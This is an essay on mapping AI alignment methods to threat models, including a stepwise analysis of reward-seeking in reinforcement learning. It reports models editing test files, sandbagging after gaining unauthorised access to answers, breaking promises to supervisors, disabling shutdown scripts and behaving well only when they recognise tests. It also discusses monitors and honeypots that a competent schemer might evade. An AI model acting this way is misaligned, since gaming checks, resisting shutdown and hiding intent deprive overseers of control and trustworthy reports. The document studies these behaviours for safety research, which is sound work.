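# Matching AI alignment research methods to the threats they are meant to reduce

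## Alignment methods, threat models and the gap between them

AI alignment research is the study of how to make artificial intelligence systems do what their developers and users intend, including systems more capable than the people overseeing them. It is part of the wider field of technical AI safety. Arb Research, which has reviewed that field every year since 2023, defines it as technical work to keep future systems from having large unintended negative effects on the world.

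Alignment researchers mostly describe their work by method, such as interpretability or evaluations. Threats are described by what could go wrong, such as an AI deceiving its overseers or a criminal using an AI to attack a power grid. Funders pay for a method because of a threat, and somebody should be able to state and check the claim that connects the two. A method-threat table lists these claims. Its rows are methods, its columns are threats, and each cell records what the method does about the threat and the evidence for this.

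### The main methods

Much of this research concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots. A language model is a neural network, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts until the network predicts text well. Developers don't write its behaviour line by line, so they have to shape and check it by other means.

Training on feedback is the most widespread of these methods. People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and developers adjust the first model until its answers score well. In some versions, an AI judges the answers using written principles. Arb Research reports that teams at most of the large AI companies do this work.

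That arrangement is weak on tasks people cannot judge, because they cannot tell which answers to reward. Scalable oversight covers ways for people to supervise AI on such tasks. *My Overview of the AI Alignment Landscape* (Nanda, 2021) describes one of them, debate, in which two AI systems argue and a judge picks the winner. If the debaters are evenly matched and true claims are easier to defend than false ones, the true answer should win even when both debaters are far more capable than the judge.

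Interpretability is research on what happens inside a neural network and how that produces its behaviour. Some researchers try to reverse-engineer the computation piece by piece. Others build probes, small tools that detect a single concept, such as deception, in the network's internal activity.

Evaluations test what a model can do and what it tends to do. Existing ones cover knowledge of biological and chemical weapons, the ability to finish long tasks without help, and the ability to tell a test from real use. An evaluation does not change the model, so its value depends on the decisions people make based on the result.

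Some researchers look for designs that are safe by construction. In one proposal, the AI must deliver its output, such as a piece of code, with a quantitative guarantee that the output meets a formal specification. In another, developers build a system that models the world and helps with science but does not act as an agent.

Multi-agent research is the study of what happens when many AI systems, often with different owners, interact. Researchers borrow from game theory and build test environments for groups of AI agents.

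Theory covers attempts to define agency, optimisation and alignment mathematically, and to prove what a safety procedure would achieve given enough data and computing power. Its results may apply to systems that do not exist yet, which makes them hard to test.

Many lists also include control. Control researchers assume that a model may be working against its overseers, and they design ways to get useful work from it while catching sabotage.

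### What a threat model is

The term "threat model" comes from computer security, where engineers ask who might attack a system and how. AI companies keep that meaning when they write about misuse. One developer, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), defines threat modelling as a structured way of identifying how "threat actors" could use advanced AI to cause a catastrophe. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, prefers "risk pathway modeling" because some AI risks involve no clear attacker. Alignment researchers have mostly kept the older term but use it more broadly, to mean a step-by-step account of how AI could cause serious harm.

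In *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, describes a threat he calls bad generalisation. Developers train a neural network on many tasks, it acquires general skills, and people come to rely on it. Then the world changes, because of a pandemic for instance, and the system uses its general reasoning to adapt. It still has a large effect, but it no longer does what people want. Nanda gives the everyday example of an AI assistant that keeps booking face-to-face meetings during a pandemic.

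Shah divides a threat model into a development model, which explains how people come to build the powerful system, and a risk model, which explains how that system leads to catastrophe. A threat model that lacks either half is a poor guide to research. The older picture of an AI that single-mindedly maximises a fixed goal has a risk model, in which the system seeks power and resources and resists being switched off. That suggests remedies, such as designing systems that optimise only mildly, but without a development model nobody can say whether those remedies would apply to anything developers will build. The claim that powerful AI will come from scaling up language models has a development model but no risk model. No remedy follows from it because it doesn't explain how harm would occur.

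With both halves in place, Shah could list five responses to the single threat of bad generalisation: train on the right objective, use interpretability to check that the network learned the right concept, use adversarial training to search for failures, choose data and architectures that lead the network to generalise as intended, and detect unfamiliar situations so that the system can fall back on a safe policy.

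### Two lists, drawn up separately

Overviews of the field tend to be organized either by method or by threat. In 2025 a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley posted a taxonomy of technical safety research under eight headings, including alignment, security, and interpretability and transparency. The researcher stated that the categories follow research areas, not threat models. A commenter replied with a spreadsheet of the same topics, adding columns for others to fill in on whether and how work on each topic reduces catastrophic risk.

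Arb Research has partly connected the lists. Its 2025 review covers about 70 research agendas (named lines of work by identifiable people) and sorts them largely by type of solution. The reviewers then labelled agendas with the problems they might help to solve. They took these problems from a list that the researcher known as davidad published in 2023, which the review's website reproduces as *Orthodox Problems* (2025). A reader of the previous edition, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024*, had asked for a one-screen table with those problems along one axis.

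In the *Methodology*, the reviewers call the labels a "best guess" about what each agenda would affect if it succeeded. They spent about two hours on each entry and say they specialize in almost none of the work. The problems also differ from threat models. "Value is fragile and hard to specify", for example, describes a difficulty but leaves the reader to work out how it leads to harm. The review leaves out misuse, so it cannot link any agenda to that threat.

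Authors who start from threats leave the opposite gap. *Clarifying AI X-risk* (2022), by DeepMind's safety team, sorts published threat models by technical cause and by the path from that cause to catastrophe. The team wanted to help generate and prioritise research projects, but the classification doesn't include methods. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a more official document, arranges its main chapters by activity, such as assessing risks and developing trustworthy systems, and gives a separate list of priorities by policy area. Loss of control, though clearly a threat, appears as a subsection of risk assessment.

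Nanda's overview, now a historical document, helps explain why the lists are hard to merge. It sorts alignment work by motive. Some researchers start from one threat model and work on whatever would block it. Others are unsure what will go wrong and choose what Nanda called "robustly good approaches", work that seems useful under many possible futures. The remaining categories were plans for building safe AI, clearing up confused concepts, and recruiting people to the field. Nanda's leading example of a robustly good approach was interpretability, a field in which he disclosed he had just taken a job. He argued that it might reveal that a network had learned the wrong goal, give a last chance to catch a dangerous system before release, provide real examples of misaligned systems to study, or help rival developers trust one another's systems.

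Those are different threats, or at least different steps in them. Nanda observed that researchers working on such approaches often agree about what to do next, but for very different reasons. He also warned that "robustly good" was a rough heuristic, and that an approach's downsides could still outweigh its benefits. Work of this kind still belongs in the table. Placing it there means making claims in several columns, and each claim can be wrong separately.

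### Why research gathers around methods

Part of the explanation is that researchers can use the same tools to study many different harms. Software for reading a network's internal activity is one example. Learning to use it well takes time, and students learn from experienced users, who are also the natural reviewers of the resulting papers. Publication also favors work on techniques, because a new technique with a measured improvement is enough for a paper, while a lower chance of some future catastrophe is very hard to show in one.

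This account is largely inference, since there is little direct evidence of how alignment researchers choose what to work on. Arb Research's review offers some. The reviewers say an agenda is defined by similar methods, similar aims, "or something sociological about leaders and collaborators". They admit that, despite trying to include early and unclear work, they mostly capture problems on which one can already write a paper. They also quote Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as saying that he very rarely gets to decide what anybody works on, because researchers work on what they are going to work on. Their entry on "pragmatic interpretability" describes people who start with interpretability skills and then apply them to concrete safety problems, such as detecting hidden goals.

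One advantage of this arrangement is that people who disagree about the future can share code, check one another's results and train students together. A method can also stay useful after the threat model that first justified it is outdated. Nanda has marked the long draft behind the overview, *An Introduction to the AI Alignment Landscape*, as "extremely out of date", but the interpretability techniques of that period still have uses.

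The drawback of sorting research by method is that it can hide differences in what each threat requires of a method. For example, two researchers may both build probes. One wants to catch criminals asking a chatbot for help with a weapon, and needs a probe that uses little enough compute to run on every conversation and seldom raises a false alarm. The other wants to catch a model that is hiding its aims, and needs a probe that still works when the model has learned to evade it. A paper reporting better probes may be useful to the first researcher but almost irrelevant to the second. Sorting by method also makes neglected threats hard to see, because a threat nobody works on has no conference or reviewers and leaves no gap in a list of methods.

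### A small method-threat table

Most of the material for a first table comes from Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025). The plan groups severe risks from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad, human-level or greater abilities, into four areas. In misuse, a person deliberately uses the system to do harm. In misalignment, the system knowingly does harm that its developer did not intend. Structural risks arise from the interaction of many people, organisations and AI systems, where no single change of behaviour would have prevented the harm. The fourth area is mistakes, which the plan leaves to ordinary safety engineering.

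| Method | Misuse | Misalignment | Structural risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on feedback | Teaches the model to refuse harmful requests; may also make it a more useful tool for a malicious user | Rewards intended behaviour, as far as overseers can recognise it | Indirect: lets regulators hold models to loosely worded rules |
| Interpretability | Internal activity helps monitors to spot attempts to reach dangerous capabilities | Strengthens other safeguards, such as oversight and monitoring | Speculative: Nanda suggests it could help rival developers to cooperate |
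| Evaluations | Show whether a model is capable enough to need safeguards | Test whether safeguards are necessary and sufficient | No entry: Shah and colleagues put these risks out of scope |

Interpretability has an entry in all three columns. Monitoring a model's internal activity for misuse is a defined engineering task that a developer can test today, while the entry under structural risks is a hope about how companies or states might behave. A funder therefore can't conclude from the three filled cells that interpretability covers all three threats.

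As the misuse column shows, reducing this threat takes several methods. Evaluations reveal the danger but don't remove it, refusal training can fail against a determined user, and monitoring is needed to catch what gets through. Shah and colleagues add measures not listed in any row, including access restrictions and security against model theft. The November 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes developers already combining safeguards in training, in deployment and in monitoring afterwards, so that the failure of one does less damage.

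A cell can also record a harm, because a method may make a threat worse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, since a system that faithfully serves its user will also serve a malicious one. They are reasoning about future systems, not reporting measurements, and they hold that alignment without this side effect is possible in principle. Their argument is still reason enough not to list "training on feedback" as purely a benefit in the first column.

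The threat categories overlap. Shah and colleagues describe a misaligned AI that recruits a malicious person to help it copy itself out of the developer's computers, which combines misuse and misalignment. They expect the safeguards for each to remain useful in this case, but acknowledge that such combinations may need their own safeguards.

### Decisions that depend on the table

A funder's first decision is where the next grant goes. Two proposals in the same row can look like duplicates but address different threats, as with the two kinds of probe, and two from different rows can look like diversification but address the same step of the same threat. A funder must also decide whether to invite proposals by method or by threat. Calls organized by method bring in people with proven skills, while calls organized by threat may draw attention to a column with few entries but don't ensure that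 anyone is equipped to respond.

In 2021, a reader of *My Overview of the AI Alignment Landscape* asked Nanda how resources were divided. He replied that the distribution was certainly uneven, with much of the industry's effort going into aligning language models using human feedback. He wanted a more even spread, for the sake of exploration and diversification. He also thought senior researchers' time was scarcer than money. If he is right, a funder with a growing budget cannot fill a gap just by offering grants.

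Researchers can usually change the threat they work on (the table's columns) more easily than their method (its rows). Changing method can take years of retraining, while someone who already builds probes can move from misuse to hidden goals within a project or two. The table gives that person a reason to prefer one threat over the other, and it also helps them design the work. A probe meant to detect hidden goals has to be tested on models that try to conceal them, and the researcher needs to know this before the experiments begin.

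## Writing a list of threats that research can be matched to

The threats in the columns of a method-threat table can be as broad as "misuse" or as specific as a single event during a training run. Published lists of AI threats use roughly three levels of detail: broad areas of risk, core problems, and single steps in a causal chain. A funder will probably want all three for different purposes.

### Three levels of detail

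The small table in the previous section used broad areas from Google DeepMind's safety plan. Shah and colleagues separated these areas by which countermeasures are likely to work. The adversary is the user in misuse and the AI in misalignment, and defending against a hostile person can be very different from defending against a hostile system. Mistakes have no adversary. For example, an AI agent running a power grid might burn out a transmission line because it lacks the information that the line needs maintenance. Structural risks come from things like incentives and culture. Cyberattacks don't have their own area, presumably because they could come from either a criminal using an AI or a misaligned AI acting unasked.

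Areas of this kind are useful for dividing responsibility and checking that a portfolio doesn't leave out a whole class of danger, but they are little help in deciding on a single grant. Shah and colleagues define misalignment to include deception, loss of control, and even a system that training has led to sincerely believe that some harmful action is good. Almost any alignment project is relevant to some part of this definition.

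Core problems are narrower. The obvious example is davidad's 2023 list of 13, which the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety attaches to research agendas. The review prints them in one sequence, but the grouping below separates them by the kind of claim each one is. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people, and a pivotal process is a course of action sufficient to prevent an AI catastrophe.

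| Kind of claim | Problems on the list |
|---|---|
| How a system could end up with unsafe aims | Human values are fragile and hard to specify; goals learned in training misgeneralise to new situations; humanlike minds are not necessarily safe |
| How capable agents tend to behave | They seek resources and self-preservation whatever their final goals; they have reasons to resist shutdown and modification |
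| How a system could get past its overseers | It fools human supervisors; it hacks software supervisors; it escapes from confinement |
| What makes a rescue plan difficult | Pivotal processes need dangerous capabilities; the plans are probably too complex for people to check; the process has to be fair; people cannot bargain as equals with a superintelligence |
| Competition | Someone else deploys an unsafe superintelligence first |

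A list like this is useful for finding technical questions and for noticing when two research agendas have the same goal but use different vocabularies. Most of its entries describe only part of a threat. For example, hacking a software supervisor could be one event in many different catastrophes. The entries about rescue plans describe obstacles to a strategy, not ways for AI to cause harm.

The finest level of detail is the single step, such as a model recognising that it is in a test. At this level, a researcher can design an experiment, and a funder can compare two methods aimed at the same event. But one threat may need half a dozen steps, and nobody would keep a list up to date if it broke down every threat that way. A workable compromise is to use the broad areas as headings, list a dozen or so threats under them, and spell out the steps only for threats that someone is about to spend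 money on.

### Four tests for an entry

Each entry in the list should name a cause that someone can study, such as "a model learns to please its grader even when its developer wants something else." "Loss of control" is an outcome that many different causes could produce, so a researcher wouldn't know which one to study.

Research should also be able to break the chain somewhere. "Someone else deploys an unsafe superintelligence first" is a real worry, but a funder of purely technical work can affect it only indirectly, for example by making safety measures cheap enough that rivals adopt them. A funder who also pays for policy work has more options. Whether an entry passes this test depends partly on who is using the list.

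Each threat should be described so that evidence could show it is absent. No result from existing models can count against the claim that a superintelligence could fool its supervisors, because one can always imagine a more capable system. The entry could instead make the narrower claim that current models can get expert reviewers to accept wrong answers on a certain kind of task, which a test could show to be false.

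Finally, no entry should duplicate another. On davidad's list, "corrigibility is anti-natural" means that an agent pursuing a goal has reasons to resist shutdown or modification. "Instrumental convergence" means that capable agents will try to preserve themselves and their goals and to acquire resources. These threats overlap heavily, so a table with a column for each would count one project on shutdown twice.

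### A threat in six steps: pleasing the grader

In reinforcement learning (RL), a model produces an answer, a grader scores it, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader is usually an automated process, such as a set of tests that a program has to pass. The model may learn to do what its developer intended, or it may learn to work out what the grader will score highly and do that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls the second outcome reward-seeking. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, nobody can tell the two outcomes apart from the model's behaviour.

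The table below turns the threat into steps, using a model that writes code as the example.

| Step | In the coding example | Research that could break it |
|---|---|---|
| Training rewards approval | Code that passes the tests scores well | Graders that also judge how the model did the task |
| Approval becomes the aim | The model learns to look for whatever the tests check | Studies of which training conditions make this habit spread, and changes to those conditions |
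| Approval and intent diverge | Editing the tests would also earn a pass | Scalable oversight; searches for loopholes in training tasks |
| The model tells the situations apart | It recognises a task where editing the tests will pay | Interpretability; evaluations that models cannot distinguish from real use |
| The model acts | It edits the tests | Control, such as removing access to the test files |
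| Nobody intervenes in time | The faulty code goes into use | Monitoring, and people with the authority to stop the system |

RL is designed to reward behaviour that earns approval, so no experiment is needed to show that it does. Researchers can change which behaviour earns approval. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained two open models on coding problems where only the test results counted and no one supervised the process, and both models learned to edit the test files.

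It is much harder to show that approval has become a model's aim. Højmark and colleagues, mostly at Apollo Research, did so by changing what models believed about their graders. They used a language model to write thousands of documents, including style guides, news articles and meeting transcripts. In one set, the grader preferred a trivial feature of code, such as double quotation marks, and OpenAI's leadership preferred the opposite. A second set reversed the preferences. The team trained one copy of a model on each set and then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks. The documents described what people and graders preferred but never how an AI behaved, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate.

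Setting two parties against each other was necessary. In early trials with one party's preference at a time, models assumed that everyone else wanted the same thing, and the results didn't reveal whom they were trying to please. The final measure compares the two copies:

gap = logit(rate of the feature when the grader prefers it and the rival does not) − logit(rate of the feature when the rival prefers it and the grader does not)

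Here logit(p) is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). A positive gap means the model agrees with the grader. The logarithm lets us compare features that start out rare with ones that start out common.

To check the method, the team trained three versions of an open model: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right party in most tests. The exception was the version trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four evaluations, as the original model already had.

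Højmark and colleagues then studied OpenAI's o3, using four checkpoints (copies saved at different points in training) from an RL run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. For each checkpoint, they trained 36 altered copies and tested them on 14 coding evaluations. The grader's influence rose between the early and late checkpoints against all three rivals: users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. Results changed comparatively little in contests that didn't involve the grader, which counts against the simplest alternative explanation, that later checkpoints are just better at absorbing documents. The rise was clear on short programming tasks and on a test of promise-keeping, and mixed on two of the other main evaluations.

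All of this comes from one training run. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) tried the same approach on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RL, and did not find the effect. The effect may depend on the amount or kind of RL. The null result is also hard to interpret because Højmark and colleagues had needed many rounds of adjustment to get reliable results, and had warned that a null finding on a new model might only reflect a poor set-up. Still, the third test requires this kind of evidence. If the gap stayed near zero across several developers' training runs, a funder would have good reason to give the threat less weight.

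#### Why the habit might spread

Training can reinforce a habit that the grader doesn't check for. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this process with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In the equation's simplest form, the change in a trait's average equals the covariance between the trait and fitness, divided by average fitness. In RL, the score corresponds to fitness.

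Suppose that 20% of a model's answers involve guessing what the tests check. Those answers pass 90% of the time and the others pass 60% of the time, so the overall pass rate is 66%. The covariance between guessing and passing is 0.048, and dividing it by 0.66 gives about 0.07. If training made answers more or less common in proportion to their pass rates, guessing would rise from 20% to about 27% of answers in one round. Real training is messier, but when Soubki and colleagues applied their version of the equation to language models, its estimates closely tracked the changes they observed. Their result concerns traits in general, so it describes one way reward-seeking could spread but doesn't show that it spread this way in o3.

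Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), which Teun van der Weij and colleagues wrote with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, has a similar purpose. Arguments about why training makes some traits more common have mostly been qualitative. The paper introduces trait selection decomposition, a framework that expresses the pressures of training as measurable, comparable quantities, and the team checked it on several models and training set-ups. One prediction is that, for the same amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* reaches a related hypothesis using a toy mathematical model, in which the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more diverse the training must be for it to take over.

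If the prediction holds, more varied training could reduce one threat in the table and worsen another. It is a standard remedy when a model has learned the wrong goal, because it exposes the model to cases where the wrong goal and the right one call for different behaviour. But it may do nothing against reward-seeking, since a model that correctly guesses what the grader wants will score well in the new cases too. It may even make reward-seeking more common.

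A model might seek approval as an end in itself, or it might seek approval to protect some other goal, for example by avoiding changes to its values. Højmark and colleagues' measure can't distinguish these cases while a grader is present. The later steps differ, because a model with a hidden goal has a reason to behave well until oversight no longer matters, and then to stop. A threat list should probably give the hidden-goal case a separate entry and note which steps the two cases share.

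#### From a habit to harm

Plenty of evidence shows that approval and intent diverge in practice. Højmark and colleagues recount an evaluation in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to expose tests it was not supposed to see. In another case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score would have looked suspicious.

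Divergence during training also seems to contribute to the previous step. Højmark and colleagues applied their measure to the two models that had learned to edit test files. On one feature of coding style, one model shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for its unmodified version. The other shifted by 15 points, compared with 2. The steps are therefore not a strict sequence, and closing loopholes in training tasks could weaken two of them at once. Some developers also tell a model during training that a known exploit is acceptable, so that using it isn't disobedience. This reduces the damage but can still have unwanted effects elsewhere.

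Models can already recognise some of the relevant situations. OpenAI reports that models' awareness of being evaluated has influenced the results of behavioural alignment tests. Some of this awareness never appears in a model's written reasoning. In Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of internal activity found signs of it in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where the prompt didn't mention grading. Anthropic's researchers found that Claude Fable 5 represented easily exploited environments differently from others. When they suppressed its internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell. This intervention provides stronger evidence than a correlation, and it makes interpretability a plausible way to address this step.

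The best evidence for the step from recognition to action is an experiment on honesty. Højmark and colleagues gave o3 checkpoints a coding task in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish the job. One set of documents described a grader that rewarded task completion and OpenAI leadership that demanded honesty. The other set swapped the two preferences. The late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time in the first condition and 9% in the second, compared with 40% and 24% for an early checkpoint. In log-odds, the gap between conditions grew from roughly 0.7 to 4.2. A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, showed the same pattern.

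The belief that graders reward task completion didn't create the dishonesty behind the 87%, because the late checkpoint broke its promise about that often before it had seen any of the documents. The rate fell to 9% when the model believed that graders reward honesty, so its good behaviour seems to have depended heavily on what it expected to be rewarded. The checkpoint had no safety training, so the released o3 might have behaved differently. Removing the editing tool, a form of control, would be the simplest way to block this particular act, but the developer would lose whatever useful work the tool made possible.

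The evidence is thinnest for the last step. In one published transcript, the late checkpoint wrote in its reasoning that it was about to deceive its supervisor, and a monitor reading that text could have stopped it. Such warnings are not reliable, however. On tests designed to provoke reward-seeking, the early and late checkpoints wrote about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at it in 39–42%, so some of those actions came without a written warning. These were also mostly short programming tasks, so they provide little evidence about how often a company would notice similar behaviour in a project lasting weeks, or how quickly it would act. A funder persuaded by the earlier steps might reasonably spend the next grant on this one.

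### Common errors in threat lists

An entry is too broad if every method fits it. One way to check is to name valuable safety research that would do nothing about the threat. For reward-seeking, an example is protecting a model from theft, which has no effect on what the model learned from its grader. An example is hard to find for "misalignment". If nobody can think of one for an entry, that entry should be split into narrower ones.

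Lists also reflect their writers' assumptions. The Shallow Review acknowledges that davidad's list of problems is noncanonical and belongs to one "orthodox" view of the field. Much of that list concerns a superintelligence and the drastic action needed to prevent a catastrophe. Reward-seeking falls somewhere between the entries on misgeneralised goals and fooling human supervisors, but neither entry mentions graders, so someone working only from this list could easily miss this threat.

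A developer's list of threats reflects the developer's own priorities. Shah and colleagues leave out structural risks partly because these often need new norms or institutions, and each may need its own approach, so an AI company is badly placed to address them. They leave out mistakes because they consider severe accidents much less likely than misuse or misalignment, and think testing and gradual deployment can reduce the risk further. These reasons are sensible for a company, but a government or foundation that can pay for new institutions should include structural risks. Shah and colleagues also defer novel risks from superintelligence to future work. Those risks are where davidad's list is strongest, so the two lists together cover more than either does alone.

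*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 assessment by SaferAI, examined the published safety policies of twelve AI companies. Nine monitored two to four areas of risk, typically chosen from cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Most didn't explain why they left out the others. OpenAI and Meta published criteria for including a risk, such as being plausible, measurable and severe, but didn't show how the excluded risks failed to meet them. Only Meta and xAI published concrete threat scenarios or causal pathways.

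None of the twelve companies committed to a process for discovering new kinds of risk. Such a process might find threats missing from the usual lists, such as harm that a model does to outsiders while its developer is still testing it. SaferAI scored only what the policies contained, so the companies may do more in private. It also assessed Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which Anthropic has since replaced.

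Cohere, which had the lowest overall score, did give a reason for one of its omissions. It excluded self-replicating AI, along with radiological and nuclear risks, because it judged studies of their likelihood to be "limited in their methodological maturity and transparency". A threat may be real even if the evidence for it is weak, and a funder might see immature research as a reason to pay for better studies. But because Cohere wrote its reason down, others can dispute it and ask the company to reconsider when better studies appear.

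## Stating how a method is meant to reduce a threat

Arb Research gives a short "theory of change" for each agenda in its *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*. For pragmatic interpretability, the theory is roughly that researchers can quickly build monitoring and control tools with a measurable effect on problems such as hidden goals. This would be a reasonable first draft of an entry in a method-threat table, since it names some tools and a danger. But it leaves out who would use the tools and at what point in the threat they would help, and it is hard to think of a result that would lead anyone to withdraw it.

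### The parts of a testable claim

A researcher can test a cell if it states what the method produces, who uses that output, which step of the threat this use breaks, what must be true for the method to work, and what result would show that it doesn't. For example, a probe intended to stop a chatbot from helping someone build a weapon produces a score for each conversation. The developer's safety team uses the scores to block or review high-scoring conversations, which breaks the step where the malicious user receives instructions.

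Some of the conditions can be calculated. Suppose that one conversation in 10,000 is malicious, and that the probe catches 90% of those and flags 1% of harmless ones. In a million conversations, it would catch 90 of the 100 malicious ones and raise 9,999 false alarms. Fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real, which the 90% catch rate alone doesn't show. The claim therefore depends on an inexpensive second check, or on enough staff to read the roughly 10,000 flagged conversations.

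Naming who will use a method matters because good tools often go unused. Google DeepMind now runs probes against misuse in its Gemini models. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, call deploying them "quite a complex change in production" because probes touch many parts of the company's infrastructure. They say the company's policy on severe risks helped by prompting work on safeguards well before anyone needed them. A team outside the company could build a better probe that has no effect because nobody deploys it.

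Before the experiments begin, researchers should write down what result would disconfirm their claim, preferably with a numerical threshold. For the weapons probe, that result might be testers getting past it more than one time in five by rephrasing their requests. Without a threshold set in advance, people can explain away almost any disappointing result.

### Preventing, detecting, limiting damage and informing

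The right test also depends on what the method does. Some methods prevent harmful behaviour from arising. DeepMind developed one of these, myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, to prevent multi-step reward hacks, in which a harmless-looking early action sets up a later one that fools the grader. An overseer rates each action by how useful it seems for the future, and training rewards the model only for that rating, not for the action's later results. Shah and Farquhar point out that this removes the incentive for a multi-step hack even if the overseer could not have spotted it. To test the claim, researchers can train one model this way and another normally, then count each model's reward hacks.

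Detection can show that a problem exists, but someone still has to fix it. DeepMind's honeypot evaluations place a model in realistic situations, taken from actual use, and give it an opportunity for sabotage that a well-aligned model would be unlikely to take. Shah and Farquhar guess that these evaluations will miss a very competent schemer (a model that strategically hides its aims) but may catch earlier, less competent ones. A cell for a detection method should include a limit like that, the rates of missed cases and false alarms, and who can act on an alarm.

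Other methods, such as withholding permissions from an AI agent, limit the damage it can do without changing its aims, so measuring its aims doesn't show whether the method works. A better test is to give a red team (people paid to attack the system) a model that is trying to do harm, and measure how much harm the restrictions fail to prevent.

Finally, some research only informs other work. DeepMind's "model forensics" investigates whether malign intent caused a model's suspicious behaviour. The finding can't protect anyone until somebody uses it, so the cell should name the decision it informs. For example, "tells auditors whether to retrain the model or rewrite its instructions" is specific enough to be proved false, while "improves our understanding of deception" is too vague.

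Interpretability can serve any of these purposes, so its row is unusually hard to fill in. Interpretability researchers have also argued more openly than researchers working on the other methods about what their work is for.

### Google DeepMind's change of direction

For years, interpretability's ambitious goal was to reverse-engineer neural networks completely, like reconstructing readable source code from a finished program. On 1 December 2025, the Google DeepMind interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, announced that it had dropped this as its main goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* sets out the team's new approach, in which interpretability researchers pick problems that matter for a good outcome from AGI, prefer those that suit their skills, and measure progress on proxy tasks.

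A proxy task is a measurable task on today's models that stands in for a goal concerning future ones. The team calls the future goal a "North Star". If the aim is to catch a scheming AI, one possible North Star is to identify hidden goals in powerful future systems. For the proxy task, one group trains a current model to have a hidden goal, and other researchers try to find it without knowing what it is. A proxy task is good if success on it would make the researchers more confident that they had made progress towards the North Star. In the table, the North Star corresponds to the step to be broken, and the proxy task is where the disconfirming result could appear.

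The team gave two main reasons for the change. First, models had become much more interesting to study, because they now exploited flaws in graders, recognised tests and showed other behaviour that researchers had previously only theorised about. Second, progress on reverse-engineering had been disappointing. Most techniques struggled with large models that reason at length and use tools. Networks also show "self-repair", in which other parts compensate when a researcher disables one, so the results of such experiments are hard to interpret. The team still wanted reverse-engineering to continue, but as one of several approaches, all judged by the same tasks.

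It also recommended trying the simplest method first, based partly on its own investigation of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which seemed to resist being shut down. The model was solving a series of maths problems in a computer terminal when a message warned that the system would shut down if the model asked for the next problem. Gemini sometimes disabled the shutdown script. Studying the internals of such a large model is expensive, so the researchers first read its written reasoning. Gemini appeared to be confused, since it could not both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When the researchers added an instruction that shutdown took absolute precedence, it always complied. Starting with its internals would have been far more expensive and led to the same answer. The research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with this instruction, so the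 explanation may not hold for every model.

### Why the team cut back work on sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for breaking a network's internal activity into parts that people might understand. At any point in the calculation, this activity is a long list of numbers, called an activation. An SAE is a second, smaller-purpose network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them:

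x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here x is the activation, b is a constant, each d is a direction from the dictionary, and each f is the strength of that direction. The tool is "sparse" because nearly all the strengths are zero for any one activation. Researchers hoped each direction would match a single concept, such as deception or a particular city.

The usual measure of progress was how accurately an SAE could reconstruct activations using only a few directions. Google DeepMind's researchers spent much of 2024 on SAEs and found designs that improved this score. They now consider it a serious mistake to have relied on that score. A perfect reconstruction would have been wonderful but was never likely, and nobody could say what a slightly smaller error meant. They say they learned little in their first six months about whether SAEs gave an interpretable account of a network.

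Predictions about tasks were more informative. If sparse autoencoder (SAE) directions match real concepts, a probe built from a few of them should rely on the right concept and keep working on unfamiliar data. These probes mostly didn't generalise better. One partial exception was detecting personal information, where SAEs seemed to help, although they did worse than the alternative on English-only data. Results were also poor on unlearning (removing particular knowledge from a model).

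SAEs did better at finding things nobody had thought to look for. For example, they revealed that models internally distinguish people and places they can recall facts about from ones they can't. The team concluded that SAEs are good for this kind of discovery, but that a researcher who already knows what to look for should build a dataset and study it directly. It judged SAEs useful, but not enough to justify so much of the field's effort.

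A cell should change in roughly this way when its evidence comes in. The broad claim that SAEs make detection more reliable lost support, while the narrower claim that they suggest hypotheses to auditors survived. Shah and Farquhar's July 2026 account is consistent with this. The team moved most of its interpretability effort elsewhere after mainly negative results, but still released a set of SAEs for other researchers to use on Gemma 3, one of Google's open models.

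### The model that recognised its tests

DeepMind's leading example of the new approach is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on the model and found that the rate of misbehaviour had dropped to 0%. But the model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass, so the tests were measuring its awareness of being evaluated.

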